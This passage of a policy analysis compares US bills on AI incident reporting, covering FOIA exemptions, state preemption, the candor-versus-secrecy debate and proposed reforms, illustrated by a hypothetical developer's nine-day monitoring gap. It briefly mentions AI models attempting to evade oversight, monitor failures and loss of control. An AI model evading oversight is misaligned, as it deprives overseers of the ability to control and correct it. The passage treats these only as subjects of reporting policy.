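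Warner's bill would separately require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model 21 days before release. That section has no FOIA clause, but an older statute already lets the agency withhold information about its activities.

The third proposal is an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered to a larger House bill in June. It concerns AI companies that want to jointly delay or limit a dangerous model without breaking antitrust law. They would first have to notify the Attorney General and the FTC, describing the risk and the planned restriction. Officials would have to withhold the notices "without discretion", along with anything derived from them that would reveal their substance. The public might therefore be unable to learn from the government why several companies had stopped work on a model.

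None of the clauses has a public interest exception, and only those in the Great American draft have an end date.

| Bill and record | Recipient | Exemption 3? | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Great American draft:** information shared for testing | CAISI | Yes, for three years | Only what the company agrees to release |
| **Great American draft:** audit reports | CAISI | Intended, but the citation is missing | Summaries of findings across companies |
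| **Great American draft:** incident reports | CAISI | Unclear | Anonymized annual report, from January 1, 2028 |
| **FRONTIER:** incident reports | Under Secretary of Commerce | No clause in section 4 | Anonymized annual report, from January 1, 2028 |
| **FRONTIER:** internal-use risk summaries | Under Secretary of Commerce | No clause in section 4 | Nothing required |
| **FRONTIER:** outside assessments | Under Secretary of Commerce | Intended, but the citation is missing | Redacted report and summary within 30 days |
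| **Moran:** incident and capability reports | Secretary of Commerce | Yes | Nothing required |
| **Warner:** voluntary incident reports | NIST | Yes | Anonymized public database |
| **Latta:** notices of coordinated delays | Attorney General and FTC | Yes | Nothing required |

### Larkfield's summary under two of the bills

Under current law, CAISI might be unable to justify withholding the description of the nine-day monitoring gap in the summary from Larkfield, the hypothetical developer. Under the Great American draft, CAISI could withhold the entire summary because Larkfield provided it for testing. The journalist could still request the staff memo, but officials would black out any information that came from Larkfield.

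Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield would have to file the summary with the Under Secretary. The journalist would have much the same case as against CAISI today, with a good chance of obtaining the passage about the gap but little chance of obtaining the description of the monitor. The need-to-know rule would make officials reluctant to release anything, but it shouldn't count as an Exemption 3 statute without the citation.

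If Larkfield were large enough to need an outside assessment, the assessor might describe the same gap in a report that section 5(r) exempts. The journalist should therefore ask for the company's summary and read the published version of the assessment. Larkfield might have redacted the failure from that version as information about a risk-prevention mechanism, but it would have difficulty showing that keeping a gap secret was still "reasonably necessary" after it had fixed the gap.

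### Preemption of the state laws

A federal law can preempt state laws, meaning states can no longer enforce them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause would cover laws already in force, but the summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute it targets.

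Without the duty to report, the states' anonymized annual summaries would lose their source material. Cal OES might still have to publish a report each January, since that obligation falls on the state rather than on developers, but it would soon have almost nothing to include. New York's and Illinois's summaries aren't due until 2028 and 2029, so they might never include any company reports.

The FRONTIER Act would replace the state summaries with one national summary, starting in 2028. The national summary could be more informative because the bill's definition of an incident includes any unauthorized access to a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. A larger number of incidents would also be easier to describe without identifying a company. But the bill doesn't specify what the summary must contain, and it excludes anything that would compromise a developer's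 risk-prevention mechanisms.

Preemption as written might even improve access to the reports themselves. It would replace state filings that are completely exempt from disclosure with federal ones that officials must justify withholding. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports, and section 5(r) covers only federal FOIA. California's exemption names reports submitted to Cal OES under SB 53, so it wouldn't clearly cover a copy that the state's Attorney General received from the federal government. Companies would probably ask Congress to add an exemption before the bill passed.

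The June draft has a different preemption clause, which would bar state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws about what happens once a model is deployed. State rules on internal-use summaries look vulnerable, while rules on incidents involving released models might survive.

Moran's bill could restrict what states publish, though it wouldn't end state reporting. Its ban on disclosure under state law applies to "information submitted to the Secretary". A company that sends the same account of an incident to Commerce and to Cal OES could argue that California may not release that information, even in its annual summary. California would answer that the ban covers only copies that came from Commerce. Congress could avoid the dispute by limiting the clause to those copies.

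Opponents of preemption have focused more on the loss of state authority than on records. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Sacha Haworth, who runs the advocacy group Tech Oversight Project, strongly opposes the June draft.

### Does secrecy produce candid reports?

Supporters of blanket exemptions argue that companies will write frank reports only if they know nobody outside government will read them. The NRC made this argument about the nuclear industry's private reports, and the European Commission made it about X's risk report. Business groups in California put more weight on security.

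Transparency groups answer that the ordinary exemptions are sufficient. In 2002, when Congress was considering an exemption for information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure, David Sobel of the Electronic Privacy Information Center testified that it was unnecessary because the nuclear case had already made it easy for agencies to withhold voluntary submissions. Consumer Reports has taken a similar position on car crash reports.

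Supporters can reply that the general exemptions leave companies unsure what will stay confidential. A developer writing a report today can't know how a judge will apply the foreseeable harm rule in three years, so a cautious lawyer may advise leaving information out. This argument is reasonable, and the unsettled law on Exemption 4 strengthens it.

Still, there is little evidence that secrecy makes companies more candid. The full court in the nuclear case ruled without testimony from plant employees that might have provided such evidence. Congress passed the 2002 exemption despite Sobel's objection, and GAO found four years later that the program was little used. Companies were still unsure who would see their information and how the government would use it.

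The best evidence for the candor argument comes from aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send tens of thousands of reports a year to a confidential system that NASA runs, often describing their own mistakes. They get anonymity and some protection from penalties, but NASA still publishes many of the reports in a searchable database after removing identifying details. Frontier developers would be harder to keep anonymous because there are so few of them.

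Reports that the law requires are different, because a company that stays silent risks a penalty. Drug companies must give EMA their trial reports even though it releases them, and Tesla filed crash reports late even though its crash narratives were treated as confidential. But a company can obey a reporting law and still write as little as possible, which is a bigger danger with AI incidents than with car crashes. Under Moran's bill, a developer would have to decide whether a model's behavior amounted to an attempt to evade oversight, and fear of publicity might well influence that decision.

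On this evidence, an exemption is easiest to defend for voluntary reports like those in Warner's bill and for employees' reports about their own companies. For mandatory reports, regulators could get more detail by asking specific questions and penalizing incomplete answers. Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so its drafters evidently didn't expect secrecy alone to produce full reports.

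The security argument is stronger, but it only supports withholding particular passages. An explanation of how someone got past a safeguard could help the next attacker, but the date of the incident, or the fact that a monitor failed and now works again, usually wouldn't.

### Middle courses

Congress could write a narrower exemption using language already in the FRONTIER Act. Section 5(m) lets companies redact the public version of an assessment only as far as reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, security, privacy and a few other interests. If the same standard replaced the blanket exemption in section 5(r), a judge could check the redactions when somebody requested the full report. Deleting "risk-prevention mechanisms" from the list would also help, as would limiting the phrase to details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

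Another option is to delay release. A report could become public after two years, or once the developer had fixed the problem. To keep it secret longer, the company would have to justify the extension, as chemical companies must when most of their secrecy claims expire. A set date is simpler to enforce because nobody has to decide whether the problem has been solved. Some information about weapons would need to stay secret for longer.

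Requiring useful statistics would be the least controversial change. The federal annual summary could include how many incidents developers reported, what kinds they were, how many involved internal use and how long companies took to report them. Officials could combine categories when a number was small enough to identify a company. Warner's database would go further by describing individual incidents.

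These changes would help the journalist in the Larkfield example to different degrees. Incident statistics wouldn't include the nine-day gap, because it probably isn't a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act. It might have been one under the June draft, which counted "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Delayed release would eventually reveal the gap, but perhaps after Larkfield had replaced the model. A narrow exemption could reveal it while people were still using the model, if the Under Secretary answered the request in time.
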